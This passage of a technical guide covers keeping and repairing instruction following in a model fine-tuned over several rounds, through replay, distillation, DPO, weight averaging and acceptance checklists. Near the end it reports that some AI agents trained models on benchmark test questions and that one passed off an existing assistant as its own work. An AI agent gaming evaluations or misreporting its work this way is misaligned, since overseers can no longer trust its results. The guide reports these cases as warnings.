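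*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a similar benefit over four rounds of training a driving model. Without replay, the model's loss on the original tasks rose by 41.3%. When original driving data made up half the training data, the loss rose by 4.3%, and the model kept nearly all of its improvement on the new scenarios.

Nobody appears to have compared answers written by the original model with answers written by the latest model over several rounds of domain training while measuring instruction following. On present evidence, the pump firm should let the original model answer the general prompts in round five and let later models answer only prompts about things they have learned since. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a similar choice for general behaviour, saving the original model's outputs before training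 begins and using them as the target. The firm could instead store a copy of the model after every stage and use all the copies as teachers, as in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026). In that paper, a recovery stage after replay raised the average score from 46.7 to 49.1, but the instruction-following score fell from 36.3 to 35.3.

The original model should also answer some new prompts each quarter. The answers then still come from the same model, but training doesn't keep repeating the same few hundred. Such repetition made an ability fragile in Sheikh's experiment. When a program can check whether an answer follows an instruction, the engineers should discard answers that fail.

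The exception is behaviour that the firm has changed on purpose. If the April round taught the model a new format for fault reports, training on the original model's answers would teach it the old one again. The engineers should use the April model to answer prompts that ask for fault reports, then check the answers and store them for later rounds.

Before training anything, the engineers can also have both candidate models answer the same few hundred general prompts, then compare the lengths of the answers and how often each model follows the instructions. If the October model's answers are shorter or follow the instructions less often, it shouldn't write the answers for the general data.

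## Repairing a model that has already lost instruction following

Suppose the pump firm discovers in February that its January model has fallen from 80% to 68% on IFEval. If the engineers still have the original model and the January data, they can repeat the round with more general data. Repair makes more sense when the domain training was too expensive to repeat, or when someone else did it. To repair the model, the engineers can have the original model correct the January model's answers, train the January model on preferences, or average the weights of the two models. Nearly all the evidence comes from a single repair of a single damaged model, so it doesn't show whether a repair would work as well in October as in February.

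### How the original model scores each token

In on-policy distillation, the damaged model is the student and the original model is the teacher. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The damaged model writes answers to a batch of general prompts.
2. The original model reads each answer and calculates the probability it would have given to every token at that point.
3. The gap between the two models' log-probabilities becomes the token's score.
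4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. If p₀ is the original model and p is the damaged one, the score of token t in answer y to prompt x is

Aₜ = log p₀(yₜ | x, y before t) − log p(yₜ | x, y before t).

Training treats Aₜ as a fixed number and minimises −Aₜ · log p(yₜ | x, y before t), averaged over the tokens.

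Suppose the prompt asks for a lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, and the damaged model begins "Please vote," with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Damaged model | Original model | Score Aₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| vote | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| , (comma) | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |

The original model would hardly ever start with a capital letter here, so training makes "Please" much less likely. It doesn't change the probability of "vote". It makes the comma more likely, because the original model would often have continued the sentence where the damaged model usually stops. The average score is −0.54, and its negative, 0.54, is a rough estimate of KL(new, old) per token.

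The teacher model scores each token based on the tokens before it. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because the earlier text had already made that answer predictable.

The teacher's part takes fairly little compute because the teacher processes an existing answer in one pass, whereas generating an answer takes one pass per token. Distillation needs no reward model and can train on unfinished answers. The company usually used batches of 64 prompts with four answers each. It also cites mathematics experiments by the Qwen team in which distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and gave a better result than reinforcement learning, which took 17,920. Those runs taught a model mathematics, so the compute needed to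 repair an assistant could be quite different.

### The company-document repair

Thinking Machines ran this repair on Qwen3-8B after training it on internal documents. The prompts came from Tulu 3 and were unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
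| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation regained four of the six points the 70/30 model had lost, or 67% of the loss. The company didn't report a repair of the documents-only model, so the result doesn't show how much distillation would restore in a model that has fallen to 45%. Four points on IFEval is only about 22 prompts. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

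Document knowledge rose by five points even though the repair included no documents. The model probably became better at answering questions with facts it had already learned, since it can't have learned new facts about the company from chat prompts.

### Larger losses in role-play and medicine

Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, repaired models with much larger losses, one specialised in role-play and another in medicine. During each repair, the original general model scored answers to general prompts. To protect the new skill, a frozen copy of the specialised model scored answers to domain prompts.

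| Test | Original | After domain SFT | Standard distillation | Selective distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play model: IFEval | 83.2 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| Role-play model: IFBench | 31.0 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 27.6 |
| Role-play model: Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 51.2 | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Role-play model: role-play skill | 30.9 | 41.1 | 41.2 | 45.0 |
| Medical model: IFEval | 84.7 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
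| Medical model: IFBench | 21.1 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 21.1 |
| Medical model: medical tests | 56.5 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 61.0 |

Standard distillation recovered 67% of the IFEval score the role-play model had lost, the same fraction as in the company-document experiment, but it recovered none of what the medical model had lost. The medical result is the clearest evidence that on-policy distillation from the original model can fail even when the loss is large and the training prompts are general.

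The selective version recovered 86% of the IFEval loss in role-play and 63% in medicine. The first of its two changes is to which answers the model trains on. A damaged model mostly writes tokens to which it already gives high probability, so it rarely produces those to which the original model gives a much higher probability than it does. For example, if it never adds a postscript, distillation cannot reinforce one. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled one answer at the ordinary temperature of 1.0 and several more at 1.5. They kept a high-temperature answer only if its positive scores averaged at least as high as those of the ordinary answer.

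The second change deals with scores that would make good tokens less likely. Suppose the original model gives "Dear", "Hi" and "Hello" a probability of 0.3 each as the opening of a letter, and the damaged model gives "Dear" 0.4. The score for "Dear" is ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29, so training makes "Dear" less likely even though it is a good opening. The selective version compares the original model's probability for a token with a typical probability, e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the original model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If one other token has the remaining 0.1, the typical probability is about 0.27. "Dear" is above that, so the method always drops this update. For less plausible tokens, it keeps or drops the update at random, with odds that depend on how far the token's probability is below the typical one.

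In role-play, most of the extra IFEval gain came from the first change. The second change alone gave 77.6%, no better than standard distillation. The researchers didn't repeat this breakdown for medicine, so it isn't certain that exploration also explains the medical result. For the medical model, three other distillation variants scored between 48.6% and 59.9% on IFEval.

Neither repair fully restored instruction following. On IFBench, the role-play model had lost only about seven points, and it regained 38% of that loss with the standard method and 52% with the selective one. Its score on open-ended requests was still far below the original model's. A firm that checked only IFEval would think the repair nearly complete. The medical model had no IFBench loss to repair, but its starting score of 21% left little room for one.

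### When distillation goes wrong

A distilled model moves towards its teacher's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is better. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, showed this with a small mathematics model that reinforcement learning had improved. When they distilled it towards its own earlier version, it lost almost exactly what it had gained. Distilling it towards a larger model from the same family reduced its performance to the same level, even though the larger model had scored slightly higher than the student.

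The pump firm could undo its January training in the same way. If the engineers include pump questions in the repair and score the answers with the original model, the scores will penalize every fact that model has never seen. Suppose the January model gives "40B" a probability of 0.9 as the right seal kit and the original gives it 0.001. The score is ln(0.001/0.9) = −6.8, a far stronger penalty than the one on the capital P. The engineers should either leave pump questions out or score them with a frozen copy of the January model, as in the role-play and medical repairs.

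Distillation also works badly when the two models write too differently. In experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues, a student improved more with a teacher whose reasoning resembled its own than with another teacher that had broadly similar scores. They tracked how many of the two models' most probable tokens matched at each position. This overlap rose steadily in successful runs, in one case from 72% to 91%, and barely moved in a failed run. The engineers can record this overlap during a repair and stop early if it stays flat.

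A short stage of ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers can bring the student closer to the teacher first. This gave a higher final score in the same experiments, although the student also trained on 200,000 extra answers. For a pump model that has become very terse, a brief warm-up on the original model's letters might help for the same reason. Nobody has tested whether a warm-up would have made the medical repair succeed.

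Training worked best when answers were limited to about 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, some runs collapsed late in training. The teacher's feedback became less useful further into an answer, because the text became less and less like the teacher's own output. This matters little for a model that writes letters, but a firm repairing one that writes out long reasoning should limit the length of its answers.

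The choice of prompts affects which abilities a model recovers. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B on narrow sets of mathematics problems. The student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on easier tests, but on harder competition problems it finished 3.7% below its starting score, even though the teacher was better at them. When they replaced a tenth of the school-level problems with a broader collection, the student beat its starting score on all five tests.

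Engineers should draw their repair prompts from everything the assistant has to do, while leaving out the constraint types in their held-out test. A repair that used only prompts about word limits and bullet points might not improve the assistant's letters, translations or refusals. Thinking Machines did get a model to nearly match its teacher on a competition test by training it on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, but that test measured only one kind of skill.

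Repair prompts can also go into the domain training. Wang and colleagues distilled a mathematics specialist into a student while the original model scored the student's answers to coding prompts. Five of eight scores outside the training material were higher than with distillation from the specialist alone, and the score on school mathematics was only 0.18 points lower. This method is close to replay, except that the student writes the answers to the general prompts. The pump engineers could use it only if they also taught the manuals by distillation.

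### Preference training after SFT

DPO can also repair some of the damage. When Thede and colleagues ran DPO on their legal Llama models after SFT, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, which means DPO recovered 87% of what was lost. The measure combines IFEval with FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints.

Their DPO runs started from the damaged model but used the original model as the frozen reference. This probably helps, because the pairs on which SFT did the most harm get the largest corrections. In the DPO loss, the weight of a pair's update is σ(−βd), where d is how much more the current model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. Suppose the preferred answer is a full letter and the rejected one is a single sentence. If SFT lowered the log-probability of the letter by 20 and raised that of the sentence by 5, d starts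 at −25. With β at 0.1, the value they used, the weight is σ(2.5) = 0.92, compared with 0.5 for a pair that SFT left unchanged.

Most of the preference pairs were general data, and nobody ran ordinary SFT on the preferred answers for comparison. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from either the preference training or the data.

Adding DPO after SFT improved legal scores in four of seven models and barely changed them in the other three. But on the medical test about causes and correlations, which the preference data didn't cover, the smaller Llama model fell from 17% above its original score to 49% below it. A firm that tries DPO should rerun the domain test and also check that the model still refuses unsafe requests, since preference training made some models in the study more willing to answer them.

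Thede and colleagues also caution that a recovered score may be superficial. For example, a terse model could regain points on a length measure by padding its answers. Reading some of the repaired model's answers is the easiest way to check.

The main cost for the pump firm would be the preference pairs. It could use a public set, or have the original and domain-trained models answer the same general prompts and label the original's answer as preferred whenever it follows the instructions better. A program can make this comparison for many formatting rules. The second option is cheap and targets the instruction following that the firm's own model has lost, but it is a suggestion that these experiments did not test.

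### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging needs no training at all. If θ₀ stands for the original model's parameters and θ₁ for the damaged model's, the averaged model is

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The averaged model is the same as the original at α = 0 and the damaged one at α = 1. A parameter that was 0.50 in the original and 0.58 after training becomes 0.54 at α = 0.5. Engineers can make several versions in minutes, and most of the effort goes into testing them. They have to test each version because an averaged model's behaviour need not lie halfway between that of the other two.

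Lin and colleagues tested weight averaging in 2023 as a remedy for the original kind of alignment tax, the loss of earlier abilities during preference training. They compared it with early stopping, penalties on how far the parameters move, LoRA, and a penalty for departing from the starting model's outputs. All of these protected the old abilities but reduced the preference reward somewhat. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every setting.

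They then set α separately for different groups of layers. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, perhaps because those layers represent features of language that every task uses. Choosing a separate α for each group further improved the trade-off between the reward and the old abilities.

CapTrack's 2026 results are less encouraging for domain training. Thede and colleagues merged legal models with their originals and found that giving the original more weight reduced forgetting but also lost more of the legal improvement. In a Llama model, they found the same pattern with more elaborate merging methods, including TIES, which keeps only the largest changes, and DARE, which drops changes at random. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a method can offer the best trade-off of those tested and still lose some of the domain improvement. CapTrack's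 merging results are averages over many abilities, so they don't show what fraction of the lost IFEval score merging recovered.

Running DPO on an already merged model restored part of its legal performance and kept some of the benefit of merging. A more selective edit may also lose less performance than plain averaging. Wang and colleagues compared a distilled model with its specialist teacher and removed only the part of the change in its attention weights that the comparison marked as mismatched. The model's score on one mathematics competition rose from 60.8% to 65.0%, compared with 65.8% for the original model, and it kept most of its skill on the school problems it had trained on. This is a single result on 30 problems, and the method requires a separately trained specialist.

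Averaging is a sensible first attempt for the pump firm because it takes so little compute. The engineers could test α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and plot each model's pump quiz score against its IFEval score. Distillation is worth the extra compute only if it can produce a model that beats all three averaged models on both tests.

### Alternating domain training and repair

Thinking Machines suggests alternating domain training with distillation. In the April round, the pump engineers would first train the repaired January model on the new manuals and some general data, then save a copy. They would then run the repair, using the original model to score answers to general prompts and the saved copy to score answers to pump questions. The July round would start from the repaired April model.

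Whether this keeps the model stable depends on how much of the old damage each repair reaches. Suppose every domain phase costs d points and every repair recovers a fraction r of the whole gap to the original model. After round n the gap is

gapₙ = (1 − r)(gapₙ₋₁ + d).

Suppose each round of domain training lowers the score by d = 6 points and each repair recovers a share r = 2/3 of the total gap. The gap is then 2.0 points after the first round, 2.7 after the second and 2.9 after the third, and it levels off at (1 − r)d/r, or 3 points. If each repair instead recovers two thirds of only the newest loss, the gap grows by 2 points every round and reaches 8 after the year's four rounds. Using the original model as the teacher every time is meant to produce the first outcome, because its scores still reflect damage from earlier rounds. But if old damage becomes harder to reverse and r falls to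 1/3, the gap levels off at 12 points even when each repair acts on the total gap. No published experiment measures r over several rounds of domain training.

The closest large-scale example is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model distilled in two rounds. After broad reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teachers, including one for instruction following, and distilled them into a single student. It then trained new teachers from that student and distilled again, reusing some of the first teachers. In areas that no specialist covered, the teacher was a copy of the student from before the first round.

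| Test | Before distillation | After round one | After round two | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |

The model's IFBench score rose in both rounds while it was also learning from teachers in other fields, so repeated distillation doesn't necessarily weaken instruction following. Each rise was under two points, which could be chance on a test of 300 prompts. The one-point drop in programming may also be noise.

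The experiment doesn't show that a damaged model can recover repeatedly. The student hadn't lost instruction following before either round, and its teacher had extra training in that skill. The reported 71.7% "recovery" on IFBench is therefore how much of the gap to this stronger teacher the student closed. The pump firm would instead be trying to bring its model back to an earlier level after each set of manuals, using a teacher that never improves.

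Some practical lessons still apply. The student learned poorly from teachers whose training history differed from its own until NVIDIA added a very light stage of SFT on the teachers' data. On a test of office work, the student scored 46.7 with this warm-up and 35.3 without it. Using the teacher's full probabilities worked no better than scoring only the sampled token, so the simpler method may be enough.

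A later NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), found that some scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. The pump engineers should therefore save a copy of the model every few steps and choose among the copies, rather than decide in advance how long the repair will run. They would need to score the chosen copy on a held-out test that they had not used to choose it.

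### When the original weights are gone

A firm may have only the damaged specialist, perhaps because it bought the model from a supplier or because a hosting service withdrew the original. Without the original, the firm cannot use weight averaging or the usual form of on-policy distillation, which needs the original to score text generated during the repair.

Answers that the original model wrote earlier are the best substitute, and in some experiments a little training on a model's own old answers has restored lost mathematical ability. Saved probabilities are even more useful. The replay loss that Shi and colleagues used requires the original model's probabilities only at positions in its own saved answers, so a firm could calculate them in advance. Storing all of them is impractical, because about three million answer tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000 would take 450 billion numbers.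 Storing only the 20 most probable tokens at each position would take 60 million numbers, plus the tokens' identities, and would usually cover most of the probability.

This kind of training minimises KL(old, new), whereas on-policy distillation minimises KL(new, old). *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) compared the two on reasoning tasks, with the teacher as the old model. KL(old, new) worked well regardless of who had written the text, while KL(new, old) was much more sensitive to the source and did better on the student's own text. This supports using saved answers with KL(old, new). However, in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students trained with the same direction of KL fell below their starting scores on IFEval and Arena-Hard at both sizes tested. Those students were learning new tasks with help from a larger teacher, so the risk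 may be smaller in a repair, where the model copies its own earlier behaviour.

Without saved answers, the firm could use another teacher. Any open instruction-tuned model can score tokens if it uses the same tokenizer as the student. A close relative of the original model is the safest choice because mismatched teachers can work very badly. The firm could also use models from its own earlier training rounds, though they can pass on their own damage. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) used older saved versions of a model as teachers after reinforcement learning and restored performance on some tasks that the final version had lost, even when the teachers were weaker overall. Recovery was incomplete, and some tasks got worse.

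Reinforcement learning with checkable instructions doesn't require a teacher model. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, one reinforcement-learning stage raised the IFBench score from 62.3% to 78.4%. A small firm shouldn't expect the same gain, because that stage covered many kinds of task and used batches of 8,192 answers. When NVIDIA trained its instruction-following teacher, it added rewards based on human preferences, partly to avoid the kind of overtraining shown in the flower-shop example.

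Keeping a copy of the original model is easier than any of these substitutes. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up only 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the pump firm should store the original download before the January round, along with its tokeniser, chat format and the settings used to test it.

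## Deciding whether to keep a round

At the end of each round, the pump engineers have a model that knows more about pumps and probably follows instructions a little less well. They have to decide whether to deploy it and train the next round from it. No published experiment compares rules for this decision over many rounds of domain training. The closest evidence comes from single training runs, simulations of medical software, and systems that already choose between models automatically.

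### Net value

One simple rule gives each model a single number:

net value = gain − b × loss

The gain is how much the domain score has risen from the original model's, and the loss is how much the instruction-following score has fallen. The weight b is how much one lost point matters compared with one gained point. At b = 0.5, the firm would accept two lost points for each point gained. The original model has a net value of zero, so a model with a negative net value is worse than the original.

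The company-document experiment by Thinking Machines produced three models to compare:

| Model | Gain | Loss | Net value at b = 0.1 | Net value at b = 0.5 | Net value at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 25 | 40 | 21.0 | 5.0 | −15.0 |
| 30% chat | 18 | 6 | 17.4 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| 30% chat, then distillation | 23 | 2 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 21.0 |

The break-even weight is the value of b at which two models are equally good. For the documents-only and 30% chat models, 25 − 40b = 18 − 6b, so b = 7/34, or 0.21. The documents-only model is better only below that weight, when one point of document knowledge is worth more than about 4.9 points on IFEval. For the documents-only and distilled models, 25 − 40b = 23 − 2b, so b = 2/38, or 0.05. One point of knowledge would then have to be worth more than 19 points on IFEval for the documents-only model to be better. Above a weight of 0.63,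 the company would do better to keep the original model than to use the documents-only one.

The distilled model gained more and lost less than the 30% chat model, so it is better at any value of the weight b. However, the company has to pay for the extra training.

The distilled model's two-point loss may not be real. If Thinking Machines ran all 541 IFEval prompts once on each model, the standard error of the difference between 83% and 85% is about 2.2 points, so the true change could plausibly range from a loss of six points to a gain of two. This uncertainty hardly affects the decision. With a loss of six points, the distilled model would still beat the documents-only model at any weight b above 0.06. Even if its true IFEval score were one point below the 30% chat model's, its extra five points of knowledge would make it the better choice unless b were above 5.

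### Why a point has no fixed value

Giving a point on the document quiz the same weight as a point on IFEval (a weight of 1) isn't a neutral choice, because each point is 1% of its test and so depends on which questions the test includes. If Thinking Machines had doubled the length of its quiz by adding questions that every model already answered correctly, all three gains would have halved, and the break-even weight between documents only and 30% chat would have fallen from 0.21 to 0.10, even though the models were the same.

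Some benchmarks rescale their scores to make them more comparable. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents carry out post-training. It weights each benchmark by 1 divided by the score gap between pretrained models and their official assistant versions. One point on difficult science questions counts about three times as much as one point on tool calling, because the science gap is much smaller. This is a reasonable way to reward progress on hard tests, but it doesn't measure what a customer loses when an answer is wrong.

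The pump firm can get a better estimate of b from its own records. If 700 of every 1,000 requests depend on pump facts and 300 on following an explicit instruction, one point on the quiz is worth about seven requests and one point on instruction following about three. So b is 3/7, or 0.43, if all failures are equally bad. If a failed instruction is three times as bad as a wrong fact, b rises to 1.3. This works only if the tests resemble the requests, which is another reason for the firm to write some of its own tests. The engineers should also choose b before they see the results, since it's easy to find a weight that justifies a model they already want to keep.

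### When to set a floor instead

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain can offset any loss. At b = 0.5, a gain of 25 points on the quiz would offset a fall of up to 50 points on the firm's standing instructions. That makes no sense for a rule such as never promising a delivery date. A fixed floor, a minimum score that the model must meet regardless of its gains, is better when one failure can do serious harm or when another program depends on the output. The weighted sum can then be used to choose among the models that meet every floor.

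Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, describe an automated system that uses such a limit to update small deployed models. It looks for the highest validation score while allowing at most two wrong answers on a separate set of examples that the old model got right. They chose a count over a percentage because a percentage would permit more failures on a larger test, and even one systematic failure deserves investigation. The system maintained or improved performance in all seven of their test scenarios, whereas simple retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. The system also chose its training data more carefully, so the limit may not account for the difference.

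A limit of two broken answers suits a short list of requests that the assistant must always handle correctly. It is too strict for all of IFEval, where a harmless round can easily break a dozen answers and fix a dozen others. For IFEval, the engineers need a margin, such as a loss of no more than five points, and they should require evidence that the true loss is within it.

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose the measured loss is two points. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the loss could be as high as 6.4 points, so the model fails. Comparing results prompt by prompt might reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points. The loss would then probably be below 4.6 points, and the same model would pass. An ordinary significance test would be the wrong tool because it would most easily find "no significant loss" on a test with very few prompts, which is least able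 to detect damage.

A minimum score for refusing unsafe requests needs extra care. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. It also reports that conclusions can change with the choice of benchmark or judge, and that automated judgements become unreliable when a fine-tuned model writes incoherent text. The engineers should therefore read some of the refusals themselves.

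### The reference-point error

Suppose the original model scores 80% on IFEval, and the firm allows each new model to score up to two points below the previous one. The score can then fall to 70% over five rounds, although every round passes. If the firm instead requires every model to score within four points of the original, the minimum is 76%, and at the same rate of decline the third round fails with 74%.

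A weighted sum doesn't solve this problem because it counts every lost point equally, and the tenth lost point probably hurts more than the first. If every round gains three points on pumps and loses two on IFEval, each round looks worthwhile at b = 1, however low the IFEval score has already fallen.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* for diagnostic programs that a manufacturer keeps updating. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update passed if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points, if at all.

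In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Every pair of updates therefore made both measures 1.25 points worse. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, the program ended up significantly worse on both measures. Rules that compared each update with every version approved so far limited the decline.

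Comparing only with the original version has a different weakness, because it can miss the loss of earlier gains. In another simulation, updates improved the program for a while, then alternately made it worse and better. Once the program was well above its starting level, it could match the original so easily that using the rule was almost the same as approving every update. The pump firm could have the same problem if a repair raised the IFEval score to 86% and the next round lowered it to 79%, which is only one point below the original but seven below a model the firm already has.

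Feng and colleagues also found that, in the simulation with alternating updates, comparing each new version only with the latest one gave the best average performance, because this rule's statistical tests were less demanding than those of the safer rules. The simulation used classifiers, not language models, but repeated small losses add up the same way in both. Since the pump firm also has only a few earlier models to compare with, it should keep the original as a permanent minimum standard and compare each new model with every model it has kept.

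Repeated decisions also raise the chance of at least one mistake. If the firm accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad model, and all four models in a year are bad, the risk of passing at least one is about 19%. Feng and colleagues limit this overall risk by making each test stricter, and they test each update on newly collected data. The firm could similarly add some new prompts each quarter and run all its stored models on them.

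### Automated systems and what they measure

Automated post-training systems decide whether to keep a round without a person looking at each model. In October 2026, *ImproveAnyTask* described a system that finds a model's errors, chooses a training method, trains the model and tests it again. If the score on the target task's validation set rises, the new model becomes the starting point for the next round, even if its other abilities decline. Otherwise, the system returns to the previous model.

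The system does have a check for damage, which it runs before training. It calculates the direction in which a small step on the proposed data would move some of the model's parameters. It then compares that direction with one that would fix the current errors and with others that would preserve answers the model already gets right. The score is

S = cos(proposed, fix) + min(0, lowest cos(proposed, keep)).

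The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If the proposed data have a cosine of 0.30 with the fix and −0.12 with the group of correct answers they conflict with most, the score is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

But those groups are subcategories of the target task. In a run on mathematics, they might be algebra and geometry, so the check would miss the model forgetting how to write letters. Even within the target tasks, the penalty for conflicts made little difference. The average score over six tasks was 59.0% with it and 58.0% without it, with two runs of each version. The pump firm could include general instructions among the groups to protect, but nobody has tested whether that would prevent forgetting.

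Narrow training can also lower the score on the target benchmark itself, as happened twice in a 100-hour run on IFEval. The system started from a pretrained Qwen model that scored 66.7% and produced eight successive candidates. Broad instruction data raised the score to 74.7% by the third candidate. The fourth trained mostly on specific constraints, such as letter counts and punctuation, and scored lower. The system then returned to the third candidate, restored the full broad mixture and added the specific examples. The seventh candidate reached 85.2%, but a final step focused on exact counting and word choice lowered the score to 83.0%.

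That last drop amounted to ten of the 459 test prompts, less than one standard error, so it could be chance. The system also had only 82 validation prompts for choosing between candidates, so each prompt changed the score by 1.2 points. With a set that small, a rule that accepts any increase in score will often accept one that is due to chance.

The system also had to return one of the models it had trained, even when none improved on the original. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, it started with an assistant that scored 49.8% and returned models that averaged 47.8%. A firm that automates its rounds should always include the original model and the one now in service among the candidates.

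The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically measure whether specialisation harmed general abilities. PostTrainBench doesn't measure this either. In each run, an AI agent gets a small pretrained model, one GPU for ten hours and one benchmark on which to improve the model's score. There are four models and seven benchmarks, so a full evaluation produces 28 models, each scored only on its own target. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That is fair as a description of the agent, but a high average doesn't mean that any one of the 28 models is good at more than one thing.

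One agent trained a Gemma model to score 89% on a tool-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's assistant version. Rank and colleagues point out that such a model is less general than Google's, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much less. The benchmark also starts from pretrained models, not finished assistants.

Later systems kept this method of scoring. *RSI-Master* (2026) reports accuracy on the same seven targets. *TrainExplorer* (2026) returns whichever model scores highest on its target, and its combined score of 39.0 is again an average over specialised models. Pioneer Agent does test for newly broken answers, but the deployed models in its experiments each did a single job, such as sorting customer messages by intent. The pump firm cannot tell from any of these results whether an automated round would leave its assistant able to follow other instructions.

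An agent may also be a poor judge of when to change course. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found that agents changed their training method, data source or sequence of stages in only 2.1% of the steps from one training attempt to the next. In another experiment, an agent followed all 22 suggestions for adjusting its current approach but none of the 21 for switching to a different one. When a person told the agent once, partway through, to switch, the final score was up to 17 points higher than when the agent was left to continue. If the firm's agent finds that a round has damaged instruction following, it may keep adjusting the learning rate when it ought to change the data or discard the model.

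The agent should also have no access to the acceptance tests. Rank and colleagues found that some agents trained models on test questions. One agent studied individual failures and wrote training examples to match them, and another submitted an existing assistant model as its own work. A firm that lets an agent see its minimum scores and test prompts could get a model that passes every test but still fails when customers use it.

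### An acceptance checklist

Before the round, the engineers should write down the weight b, the floors, the largest loss they will accept from the original model, and the tests they will use. After training, they can work through these steps:

1. **Check the domain gain.** Compare the new model with the one in service on both the new manuals and the old ones. If the improvement could easily be chance, roll back to the model in service, because there is no gain to set against any damage.
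2. **Check the floors.** Test standing instructions, refusals and machine-readable output against fixed limits. A model that fails any of them can't go into service yet, however well it does on the quiz.
3. **Check the total loss.** Compare instruction following with the original model and with every model the firm has kept, prompt by prompt. If the plausible range for the loss goes beyond the margin, run more prompts before deciding.
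4. **Keep the model** if it meets the floors, stays within the margin and has a higher net value than the model in service. Save its weights and all its test answers.
5. **Repair it** if it falls short but a short recovery run on a copy brings the lost behaviour back without losing the domain gain. The repaired model is a new candidate and has to go through every check again, including the domain test.
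6. **Retrain with a new mixture** if the repair doesn't work and the engineers still have the data. They should start from the model that began the round, not the damaged one, and change only the general data at first, so that they can tell what made the difference.
7. **Roll back** if the retrained model also fails or there is no time for another attempt. The firm keeps its last accepted model in service and saves the new manuals for the next round.
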